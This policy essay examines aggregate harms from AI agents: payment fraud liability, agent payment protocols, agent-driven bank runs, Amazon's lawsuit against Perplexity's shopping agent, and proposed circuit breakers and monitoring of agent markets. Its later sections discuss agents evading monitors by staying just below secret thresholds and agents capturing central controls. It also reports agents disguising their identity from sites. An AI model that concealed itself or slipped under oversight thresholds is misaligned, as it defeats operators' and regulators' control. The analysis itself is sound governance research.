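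Some evidence suggests that the problem is modest. The ombudsman for bank complaints reported relatively few about delays, and one firm said it now stops fewer genuine payments than it did at first. Frontier Economics judged the risk of wrongful account closures to be limited, but it relied partly on large banks' statements that they had not changed their procedures. People who lost an account may also have given up before reaching the ombudsman.

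The missing figures matter because liability gives banks a reason to block too many payments. The PSR counts refunds every quarter, which will reveal banks that refund too little but not banks that freeze too many payments. The FCA (2024), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, proposed tracking the number and value of payments that banks delayed and then completed. Publishing those figures for each bank would provide much of the missing data.

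The rule protects a consumer whom a fraudster has deceived, but it was not written for cases where a fake shop deceives the consumer's agent. In such cases, the consumer may never have seen the payment, or the warning that the agent clicked through. A bank could argue that nobody deceived the customer, or that letting an agent ignore warnings is gross negligence. The December consultation would be a good place to settle this.

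### What agent payment protocols record

Card companies and Google have begun to build systems that show what an agent's user allowed it to do.

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare in October 2025. The protocol uses signed requests of the kind that the Web Bot Auth group is developing. A shop can use the signature to check that Visa has approved the agent and to see whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay. The request can also include details that help the shop recognise the customer.

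Mastercard's Agent Pay, from April 2025, registers agents and gives each a substitute card number, called an agentic token. The number is tied to that agent and to the cardholder's permission. The cardholder's bank can therefore tell that an agent made the payment, and a stolen number is of little use to anyone else.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, keeps the most detailed record of the user's wishes. A user who is present at the checkout signs the exact basket and price, while one who is away signs an instruction in advance, such as to buy two tickets for under $200 before Friday. A separate record shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present. These records let the user prove that the agent exceeded its instructions if it buys four tickets, and give the shop good evidence against a dispute if it buys two as instructed.

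All three can help confine an agent to what its own user approved, but none limits what many agents do together. In the earlier example of an arena with 20,000 seats, 100,000 fans could each sign a valid instruction to buy two tickets, together authorising the purchase of 200,000 seats.

If payments carry a reliable mark showing that an agent made them, Visa or Mastercard could still use their records to tell a ticket site what share of its sales went to agents, which the site may not be able to work out itself. But this count would come after the purchase and would miss everything that happens before a payment, including the clinic's 667 requests a second, since checking for an appointment requires no payment.

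### Moving deposits on the same day

Aggregate harm is more serious when the payments are withdrawals from a bank. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank in California announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise capital. The next day its customers, many of them technology companies that followed one another's news closely, asked to withdraw about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of its deposits. They had queued about $100 billion more for the following morning, when regulators closed the bank. More than 90% of the deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw quickly.

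Agents could also cause large withdrawals by moving savings to get a slightly better interest rate. Suppose a bank has a million customers with £10,000 each, and holds £1.5 billion of that £10 billion in cash. A rival raises its interest rate by half a percentage point. Switching would earn each customer £50 a year, which is too little for most people to bother. But if 200,000 of them have agents that look for the best rate every morning and move the money, £2 billion leaves that day and the bank runs out of cash.

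Customers here are not afraid, and none gains by withdrawing money before the others. That changes if the bank has to sell bonds at a loss to pay them. Customers who see the loss may start to doubt the bank, as Silicon Valley Bank's did, and then everyone wants to withdraw before the others.

A short delay would be a good remedy at the start. Half a percentage point on £10,000 is worth about 14p a day, so a five-day wait would cost a customer less than 70p. If the agents spread their transfers evenly over those days, the bank would lose £400 million a day and its cash would last into the fourth day. It could use the time to borrow from the central bank against its bonds and loans. Silicon Valley Bank badly needed that time because it had not adequately arranged to borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency.

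Once customers are frightened, a delay may do more harm than good. From 2014, some American money-market funds, which many investors treat much like bank accounts, could suspend withdrawals if their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020, investors pulled money out faster from funds that were approaching that threshold, apparently to avoid being locked in. The SEC abolished these suspensions in 2023.

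British banks could not use their existing power to delay payments against AI agents that move their users' savings to better accounts. Banks may slow a transfer only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer (FCA, 2024), and these transfers give no such grounds. American banks generally reserve the right to require seven days' notice before a withdrawal from savings, but a bank that suddenly used this right would signal to depositors that it was in trouble.

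It would be safer for banks and customers to agree on the delay in advance. Many banks already sell notice accounts, which pay more interest to customers who accept a wait. A bank could offer instant transfers for everyday spending but require a few days' notice from agents that move savings in search of a better rate. Customers would know the terms, so they would not take the delay as a sign that something was wrong. The bank would need to make an exception for urgent needs, since some people keep next week's rent in a savings account.

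Each bank can see its own withdrawals, but it cannot easily tell whether agents made them or whether other banks are losing deposits too. Stein describes a trial with Britain's financial authorities that tracks software tools that let agents make financial transactions. Regulators could learn from this that more agents are able to move money, but not how much money those agents control or whether anyone uses the tools after downloading them.

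### Lawful customers who lost access

Payment companies have cut off lawful businesses many times, often under outside pressure. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and processors that handled payments for fraudulent merchants. Investigators sensibly started with charges that customers' banks had returned as unauthorised, because many such returns give a merchant's own bank reason to suspect fraud. In January 2014 Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million over claims that it had ignored such signs.

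The trouble with Operation Choke Point came from treating whole trades as suspicious. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks, had published a list of merchant types it associated with high risk, including coin dealers, dating services and firearms sellers alongside Ponzi schemes. Lawful businesses, especially payday lenders, complained that banks were closing their accounts to avoid trouble with regulators. The FDIC withdrew the list in July 2014, and the Justice Department confirmed in 2017 that the operation was over.

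People still disagree about how much of this the government intended. Republican staff of a House committee concluded in 2014 that the aim was to choke off lawful businesses. An internal Justice Department review in 2015 found that its lawyers had not improperly targeted lawful lenders. Both accounts are consistent with a bank dropping a lawful customer simply to avoid a subpoena. A threshold like Visa's helps here because a coin dealer with few disputes can show that its numbers are below the limit.

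President Trump's order on fair banking, signed on 7 August 2025, pushes banks the other way. It directs regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a reason to criticise banks, and to look for banks that refused customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. In December 2025 the OCC, which regulates national banks, published preliminary findings that the nine largest had all restricted some lawful industries, or required extra approval for them, between 2020 and 2023. Requiring extra approval is much milder than closing an account, so the findings do not show how many customers were cut off.

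The order would do little for someone whose account a fraud system freezes by mistake. It still lets banks refuse customers after an individual, objective assessment of risk, and a fraud score appears to qualify.

Card networks and processors can also affect what a shop sells. In July 2025 the Australian campaign group Collective Shout urged payment companies to stop serving game shops that sold games depicting rape and incest. Steam, the largest shop for PC games, removed some adult games and banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. The smaller shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, including thousands of lawful works that the campaign had not complained about. It began to restore free ones about a week later.

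Mastercard replied that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on these sites, and that it allows all lawful purchases. Visa said it does not make moral judgments about legal purchases. But Valve, which owns Steam, said Mastercard had declined to speak to it directly and had dealt with the processors and their banks instead. According to Valve, the processors then cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that may damage its goodwill.

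Both accounts could be true. Mastercard can leave its rule vague and never review a game, a bank can read the rule cautiously to protect itself, and the shop can then remove more than the bank asked for. The developer of a hidden game has nobody to appeal to, because each company can say another is responsible. A duty to stop harmful payments should therefore require whichever company orders a cut-off to identify itself, cite the rule and hear an appeal.

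## Amazon v. Perplexity and the objection from gatekeeper power

A shop can also refuse agents without help from a bank or card network. Since November 2025, Amazon has been asking American courts to keep out of its store a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. The dispute is about whether Amazon may exclude the agent, not about how many requests the agent sends. It therefore gives a good idea of what a large operator might do if it were legally required to police agents.

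### The lawsuit and the injunction

Perplexity's agent, the Assistant, is an optional feature of Comet, a web browser that works much like Google Chrome. It can search for goods and buy them on the user's instructions. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity went ahead and chose not to identify the Assistant in the User-Agent line. According to the legal-data company HaystackID, Amazon alleges that Comet gave Chrome's name there instead.

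After technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed to stop Perplexity, Amazon sued on 4 November 2025. Its main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon made a similar claim under Californian law.

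On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agents from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts until the case is decided. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* and treated Amazon's letter as enough to end any right of access Perplexity had through its users.

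Perplexity had asked for a $1 billion bond to cover its losses if the injunction turned out to be wrong. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that the judge refused because she had too little information to estimate those losses. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported the pause on 17 March.

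### Why the court held that the user "accesses" Amazon

The appeal depended on how Comet works. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes its four-step process.

1. The user asks the Assistant for something, such as a cheap kettle on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page in the user's browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
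3. Those servers work out what to do next and send an instruction back to the user's computer, such as to click on a button.
4. The browser carries out the instruction and requests the next page from Amazon. The Assistant then takes another screenshot.

Amazon argued that the visit was Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers were directing it. Eric Tung, one of the appeal judges, tried out a similar idea at the hearing in June. In his analogy, reported by Stockopedia, the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in.

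On 4 August the three judges unanimously ruled for Perplexity. They reasoned that "access" means entering a computer system, and they read "whoever" in the law to mean a person. They considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers never do, so the person who enters Amazon's computers is the user, who has an account there.

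The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, Perplexity's users might be guilty of helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to criminalise shopping with an AI browser. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook.

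This makes liability depend on the route a request takes rather than on who decides to send it. If Perplexity ran the browser in its own data centre, Amazon could receive the same clicks, made for the same customer, but Perplexity might then be the one "accessing" Amazon. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that developers avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites their agents visit.

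Following that advice would make it harder for a site to detect aggregate harm from one developer's agents. A site can fairly easily recognise 20,000 agents in one data centre as one developer's, but if they run on 20,000 home computers, their requests look like ordinary household traffic. Perplexity could still count the agents, because its servers send each instruction.

The judges were also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the judges thought this harm rather abstract and expected users to blame the Assistant for its own mistakes. Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the alleged security risks. The judges concluded that an injunction would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

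Amazon asked a larger panel of the court's judges to rehear the appeal. Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026) reports that Amazon worried a flawed ruling would dominate an area with few precedents. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### What Amazon can still do

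The Ninth Circuit wrote in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and it did not say that Amazon has to let agents in. Claims for breach of such terms can succeed where hacking claims fail. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn. hiQ won in the Ninth Circuit under the CFAA, but a court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

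Amazon's difficulty is that its rules on agents apply to customers who deploy an agent, not to companies like Perplexity, as IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out. Amazon could close those customers' accounts or sue them. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* on a post by McCarthy (2026), thinks this would be a bad outcome, because people would have to check for permission before visiting any website. But he also asks why the law should ignore Amazon's clearly stated wishes. He writes that site owners need the power to keep attackers out, and that they will also claim more of it than they need.

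Goldman compares the case with Ticketmaster's successful 2007 lawsuit against RMG, a company whose software helped brokers buy tickets. If only the user of a program "accesses" a website, it is unclear whether Ticketmaster should have sued RMG or only its customers. One way to reconcile the cases is that Ticketmaster had several other legal theories. Amazon might have some too, such as trespass to chattels, which here means interfering with someone's servers.

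Amazon can also block agents. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's new assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Customers saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent had violated the conditions they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

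The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with its own servers' activity. At a hearing in November, the judge suggested that a claim about Perplexity employees' conduct might be viable (Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December she had dismissed part of the lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers contact its store directly when someone uses the Assistant on those devices, the August reasoning would not protect Perplexity for that use.

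### Security, advertising and the reason to hide

In its October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet made shopping worse, for instance by not offering to add an item to an existing delivery. Amazon also said that Perplexity's terms allowed Perplexity to collect passwords and payment details but disclaimed responsibility for keeping them safe.

The first complaint is a weak reason to exclude an agent, since customers who dislike shopping through Comet can stop. The second is more serious. In November 2026 two Comet users sued Perplexity, alleging that it recorded every web address they visited after they turned off tracking (CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*). Nobody has proved this yet. Even if it is true, privacy law gives users a remedy against Perplexity, and such tracking wouldn't justify excluding a different developer that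 protects its users' data.

*Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports Perplexity's claim that Amazon's real aim is to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertising. PYMNTS puts Amazon's 2025 advertising revenue at about $68.6 billion, and sponsored listings don't influence an agent that picks the cheapest product. Amazon also had its own shopping assistant, Rufus, when it sued. These interests give Amazon a selfish motive, but its security claims could still be right.

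Amazon compares agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Yet Amazon has not always let other retailers decide before including them. Its Buy for Me feature purchases goods from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers, and in early 2026 small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Amazon replied that they could opt out.

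Amazon has a stronger case for requiring agents to identify themselves, because a shop needs to know which agent it is dealing with to limit it or contact its developer. But Amazon told the court that a User-Agent line would let it block the Assistant, so Perplexity had a good reason not to provide one. Developers would have much less reason to hide their agents if identifying them led to a reasonable limit instead of a ban.

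Most of Amazon's complaints would apply even if only one customer used Comet. One does concern traffic. Amazon says it had to build new systems to filter out Comet's visits, but those systems are for telling agents from people, not for handling too many requests. The case is therefore poor evidence that large shops need to throttle agents, and better evidence that they may want to exclude them for reasons other than traffic volume.

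### The brief from the ACLU and the Knight Institute

Civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity because the same law could apply to journalists and researchers. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the ACLU wrote with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argued that many investigations need software to collect what a site shows its users. Some depend on volunteers who install a browser or extension that shares what they see. Like Comet, these tools act with the user's consent on pages the user is allowed to visit.

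If a letter from the site could make using such a tool a hacking offence, the site could choose who investigates it. The ACLU recalls that Meta threatened legal action over New York University's research into political advertising on Facebook, which relied on an extension of this kind. A survey of 167 researchers found that more than 100 studies of X had been diverted, stalled or cancelled. Over half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit from X. Some of those studies may have stopped for other reasons, but the survey suggests that legal threats can deter research even when no case reaches court.

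A duty to throttle could obstruct the same research even without any threat. One group of researchers in the brief planned to create false profiles on housing and job websites to see whether the sites treated people differently by race or sex. To a website, these profiles would look like identity splitting, and a site required to stop that could delete them and say it was only obeying the law. A safe exemption would need someone other than the site to approve the research, because the site may be the one under investigation.

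### How a duty to police agents adds to an operator's power

Amazon had to argue its own case for excluding Comet. An operator with a legal duty to police AI agents could present the same decision as compliance. To carry out the duty, it would ask agents to identify themselves, decide which ones were dangerous and act before anyone could object. It could also use each of these powers to hinder a competitor. Critics of Cloudflare have already raised this concern about its control over access to many sites.

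In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect agents run by the dominant internet companies to increase surveillance, make it harder for users to leave and strengthen those companies. They prefer "agent advocates", which users control and which act in their interests. They call for wider public access to computing power and AI models, open standards that let agents work with different services, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

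But loyal agents can cause aggregate harm, as they do at the clinic. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar have a good argument against letting the operator choose whose agents may enter, but it doesn't rule out limits on all agents. If anything, limits become more necessary when agents are loyal and numerous.

A dispute in China shows how hard it can be to tell a safety measure from an attack on a rival. In December 2025 ByteDance, TikTok's owner, released a preview of a phone with its Doubao agent built in. The agent could read the screen and tap buttons in other companies' apps. Within days, users reported that WeChat had logged them out and that shopping, payment and banking apps were restricting the agent or showing warnings. WeChat's owner, Tencent, said it had taken no special action and that the agent might have set off existing security checks.

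ByteDance then stopped the agent from operating WeChat and restricted its use in financial apps, in some games and for collecting promotional rewards. The limit on rewards makes sense as protection against aggregate harm, since a shop that gives a few cents to people who open its app every day may not be able to afford the rewards if millions of agents collect them. WeChat could have had an equally good reason for its checks. But Tencent and Alibaba, which owns the shopping app Taobao, both develop their own AI assistants, and outsiders could not tell whether an app was preventing fraud or protecting its business.

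### Equal limits, published thresholds and proof

An obvious safeguard is to make operators apply the same limits to their own agents as to outside agents. Suppose a shop can serve 1,000 requests a second, but people browsing the site send 600, the shop's own assistant sends 300 and outside agents send 200. The shop has to turn away 100 requests a second. It could refuse half the outside agents' requests and leave its own assistant alone. Under an equal limit, it would cut all agents' requests by 20%, to 240 for its own assistant and 160 for the others.

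An equal limit on page requests would hardly affect the shop's assistant if it reads prices directly from the database instead of requesting web pages, so the limit would have to cover database load too. An equal limit may also hurt the shop less than an outside developer. A developer whose agent is slow may lose the customer, but the shop still gets the sale when its assistant is slow because the customer can browse its site, where they also see its advertisements.

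Published thresholds let developers adjust their agents in advance and notice when an operator departs from its own rules. Since the 1980s, American stock exchanges have published the levels at which trading stops. But a rule can be public, apply to everyone and still be unfair. An online shop could require every agent to show its user the sponsored listings, a rule that its own assistant would meet but Perplexity's would not, and that would do nothing to prevent overload. The threshold therefore needs to be based on the harm that justifies the limit, for example by comparing requests per second with the site's capacity.

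The operator should then have to prove that it reached the threshold. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's interface for businesses, saying that they strained its systems. Its own chatbot stayed in the app. That December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated. The strain may have been real, but a record of the traffic, and of what a cap would have done, would have been much more convincing than Meta's word. (Meta is thus on the other side of the argument when Amazon blocks Muse.)

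The American cable company Comcast had a similar dispute over internet traffic. Comcast, which also sold cable television, interfered with BitTorrent, a program used to share video and other files, and said it was managing congestion. In 2008 the Federal Communications Commission found that Comcast had interfered even when the network wasn't congested. A court overturned the decision in 2010 because the agency lacked the authority to make it, but by then Comcast had adopted a fairer method of managing congestion.

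Under the new method, Comcast acted only after part of its network had been nearly full for 15 minutes (over 70% of capacity for uploads or 80% for downloads). It then gave lower priority to households that had been using more than 70% of their own connection, whatever program they used. This let Comcast prevent congestion without favouring its own television service or needing to know what anyone was watching. The method works better for overload than for crowding out, which is much harder to measure.

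An operator whose site is overloaded may not have time to prove its case before acting. It could limit agent traffic at once, keep the logs and justify the limit afterwards, and the limit could end automatically when traffic falls. This would not compensate someone who missed an appointment in the meantime, but it would make it risky for the operator to claim a false emergency and would keep a short limit from becoming a permanent ban.

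### Notice and appeal

Amazon at least told Muse users that it had blocked the agent and which conditions it was relying on, while users of Doubao's phone often had to guess. A useful notice would also include the measure that triggered the limit and the time the limit ends. For a ten-minute slowdown, an automatic reply is enough, because no appeal could finish in time. A developer whose agent is excluded indefinitely should be able to appeal to someone who doesn't work for the operator.

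Users may need a right to appeal as well. A developer with ten million users is unlikely to fight over one blocked account, and a person who runs a free program has no developer to speak for them. A small clinic can't afford to hear many appeals, so it would be sensible to require an independent appeals process only of operators that people can't easily avoid.

### Limiting agents and admitting them

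A safeguard against unfair limits does little if the operator can refuse agents altogether. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes some access duties on companies the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. A company normally qualifies if it has a very large turnover or market value and a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission designated Amazon, including its marketplace, in 2023.

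The DMA would give Comet only limited help. It prohibits Amazon from ranking its own products above similar ones from other sellers. It also gives customers, and companies they authorise, continuous access to the data those customers provide or generate on the marketplace. An agent could use this access to read its user's order history. But neither provision plainly requires Amazon to let the agent make purchases.

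Another DMA provision is a closer fit for agents, although it covers operating systems and virtual assistants, not shops. Gatekeepers must let other companies' products work with the same features as their own products do. They may take measures to protect the system's integrity if these are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and the gatekeeper justifies them. A rule for agents could follow this model. An operator would have to admit agents but could limit them if it showed a good reason.

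European banks already have duties both to admit outside software and to control it. Since 2018, EU payment law has required them to let licensed companies read a customer's account data or start a payment with the customer's consent. The companies must identify themselves to the bank, and the bank must give them a connection as reliable as the one its customers use. A bank may refuse access only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent use, and it must report the refusal to its regulator.

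The same rules limit the company to four checks of the account in 24 hours when the customer isn't actively asking for information, unless the bank agrees to more. If the clinic had that rule, its 20,000 agents would send at most 80,000 requests a day, an average of just under one a second instead of 667. The clinic would still need a separate limit for sudden surges.

Open banking also shows how operators can obstruct access that the law requires. In 2020 the European Banking Authority issued an opinion about obstacles such as unnecessary extra steps for customers. Licensing has a drawback too, because someone who writes an agent for personal use is unlikely to get a licence. Requiring one may be reasonable for software that can move money, but it would be excessive for a program that looks for a dentist.

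The two duties conflict less if breaching either one carries a penalty. An operator that pays only for the harm it lets through will block too readily, as Hamdani warned about internet providers. Suppose it pays €100,000 for failing to stop a harmful surge and €40,000 for a wrongful exclusion. It will then block only when the chance of harm is above about 29%, where the two expected penalties are equal (0.29 × €100,000 ≈ 0.71 × €40,000). The right amounts would depend on how much damage each mistake does, which is hard to estimate for people who were shut out and never complained.

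When agents overload a service, its operator can meet both the duty to throttle and the duty of equal access by admitting every agent and giving each user an equal share. The duties are harder to reconcile when agents crowd out people who don't have them. A ticket seller that reserves half its seats for people without agents treats agents worse, which a strict duty of equal access might forbid. A random draw often avoids this conflict because agents gain nothing from speed. When a draw would take too long, as with a clinic appointment two hours from now, lawmakers would have to decide whether protecting patients without agents justifies making agents wait.

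## Proposed duties for platforms that serve AI agents

The duties in the earlier cases came from stock markets, ticket sales and payments. Researchers have recently proposed duties specific to AI agents, but most have not been put into practice.

### A circuit breaker for a market of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most detailed circuit breaker. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do whatever people can, might first emerge from many limited agents that delegate work to one another, without anyone noticing. They would therefore have agents trade inside a controlled market that connects to the outside world only through monitored gateways and admits only agents registered to a legal owner.

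Software would watch this market for signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of a resource, or a burst of newly created tools. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the response can range from mild to drastic:

1. The system raises transaction costs or imposes rate limits, but only on the fastest agents or on one part of the market.
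2. At the other extreme, it pauses all non-essential agent activity everywhere.
3. After a halt, it sends the anomaly for analysis. Full activity resumes once someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

Starting with the mild steps makes sense because alarms will often be false. Suppose a real overload would do €20,000 of damage. Slowing the agents, if it costs their users €2,000, is worth it if at least 10% of alarms are real. A full pause that costs users €15,000 is worth it only if at least 75% of alarms are real.

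The halt in the third step lasts until someone finishes an analysis, so an operator that wants to keep out a rival might prolong the analysis. A stock exchange's 15-minute halt avoids this risk because it ends automatically.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, to discourage constant polling. If the clinic charged a tenth of a cent per check, an agent that checked every 30 seconds would cost its user €2.88 a day, and one that checked every two minutes would cost €0.72. Many patients would probably choose the slower setting, but the charge would hardly deter a reseller who expected to sell the slot for hundreds of euros. Tomašev and colleagues concede that such taxes have drawbacks.

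They want to keep the exact thresholds secret, because agents that knew them could stay just below. For overload, that would be a good result, because a site can handle traffic just under 80% of its capacity, and publishing the threshold helps developers comply. Secrecy makes more sense against agents that manipulate prices, since they can do plenty of harm just below the level that triggers an investigation. But nobody outside can check whether an operator applied a secret threshold fairly, so the operator should at least have to show it to a regulator.

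Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed, and that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture the central controls. They also assume an operator can identify and stop every agent in the market. The clinic cannot do this with programs that reach it from the open web.

### Delays, monitoring and a separate entrance

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, starts with a more familiar market, in which a few companies sell insurance or energy and many customers have agents that look for the best price. One company cuts its price slightly, and a crowd of agents switches to it. The company then raises its price, so the agents move to the next-cheapest seller, which then raises its price too.

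One proposed remedy is a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and when it takes effect. Making the delay random would spread out a surge of decisions. Suppose 60,000 agents each decide at nine in the morning to move a customer to the same company. If every switch takes effect exactly three days later, the company has time to prepare, but all 60,000 customers still arrive together. If each switch instead waits a random time of up to three days, about 20,000 customers arrive each day.

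The other remedy is population-scale monitoring, which measures how often agents switch across several marketplaces and how closely their actions coincide. A company can see what its own agents do but not the wider pattern they belong to. The monitoring would trigger rate limits or pauses in steps, as in the DeepMind plan. However, agents can act alike for a good reason. For example, an insurer's customers should all leave if it is about to collapse.

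Most of the evidence that Reid and colleagues cite is about the problem. In the GovSim simulation, language models shared a renewable resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, they exhausted it quickly in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. This supports enforcing some limit, but it doesn't show where to set the limit or whether a delay would work. Reid and colleagues also leave to future work failures among personal agents when no organisation governs either side.

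*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the shared systems that such measures need than on any one measure, and divides these systems by function.

The first function is attribution, which means linking an agent's actions to a person or company that can answer for them. The link need not be public, and a trusted intermediary could reveal it only to a court. To show why attribution matters, Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for agents, where security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. With an average of nearly 90 agents per owner, a limit per agent would achieve very little there.

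The second is shaping interactions. Chan and colleagues propose "agent channels", separate entrances that a site can slow or close while people continue to use the ordinary one. A site could attract agents to the separate entrance by offering higher limits there, but an agent that passes for a person could still use the ordinary one. Chan and colleagues also propose commitment devices, which make promises binding. A developer could use one to promise to check the clinic's site only every two minutes as long as other developers did the same. That would remove the fear of losing every slot to a competitor.

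The third is detecting and remedying harm, through incident reports and rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions. A rollback could release appointments that an agent booked by mistake, but it couldn't undo the hour of downtime on the site.

Chan and colleagues present these proposals as an incomplete list of research directions. Some, such as signed agent identity, already exist in part. The commitment between developers would probably help the clinic most, but it would also need the most cooperation.

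### The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services that carry other people's content, comes closest to imposing a general legal duty. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks from the design or use of their services. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and children. The companies must consider whether intentional manipulation, including automated exploitation of the service, makes these risks worse. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, and to consider how those measures affect users' rights. They may, for example, change how their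 services work, so a rate limit or a draw could qualify.

The part about automated exploitation fits fake accounts better than personal agents. The clinic's patients and 100,000 fans whose agents obey the ticket limit are not manipulating anything. The wider wording about the *use* of a service could cover them. If agents took nearly every bargain on a very large marketplace, the company might have to treat this as a risk to consumer protection, which Article 34 lists as a fundamental right. But the Act doesn't mention crowding out or overload, and a company could reasonably read it as not covering either.

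Under the DSA, a marketplace can already be fined for failing to control what others do there. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that the maximum fine is 6% of global revenue, and that the marketplace AliExpress was fined €550 million in July 2026 for doing too little to prevent the sale of illegal products.

The enforcement action closest to agents is the European Commission's decision of 31 August 2026 to designate ChatGPT as a very large search engine. According to *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026), the Commission did so because ChatGPT can answer questions by searching the web. OpenAI had until the end of December to comply. The decision brings OpenAI, a major agent developer, under Articles 34 and 35, but as the operator of a search service. It is unclear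 whether its risk assessment must cover what its agents do on another company's booking site.

Other European guidance leaves the same gap. According to ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), which uses the Spanish abbreviation for the EU's AI Act, the Commission has confirmed that the Act covers agents even though it doesn't define the term. The Act mainly regulates those who build and deploy AI systems, so it does little for a site that receives too many requests from compliant systems. On competition, Goehsl's *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents fit none of the Digital Markets Act's service categories and that the Commission should be able to add new ones.

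The European Commission could clarify the DSA without new legislation. In a reply to the European Parliament, it noted that it may issue guidelines recommending measures against systemic risks (European Commission, 2026). They could recommend that a marketplace check whether customers without agents can still buy scarce goods. But the guidelines would not cover most of the operators in the earlier cases. A clinic or a driving-test agency has far fewer than 45 million monthly users, and stock exchanges and card networks are not online platforms as the Act defines them.

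### Who should act when nobody sees everything

Suppose 1,000 people with toothache use agents from the same developer. Each agent books a slot at each of the same five dental clinics and later cancels four of them. Every clinic sees 1,000 bookings from 1,000 real patients, which looks normal. Only the developer can see that its agents are holding 5,000 slots for 1,000 patients. It could stop this by letting each agent hold only one slot at a time and swap it for a better one.

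When agents from many developers overload a single clinic, only the clinic can count all the requests. Reed and colleagues recommend dividing responsibility for AI according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. By that test, the operator should control the total number of requests on its own site, and the developer should control what its agents do across many sites.

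A developer that alone limited each patient to one appointment slot would lose customers, since a patient with toothache would rather have five. The duty would therefore have to apply to every large developer. It could not reach free programs that people run at home, so clinics would still need their own defences, such as charging a small deposit.

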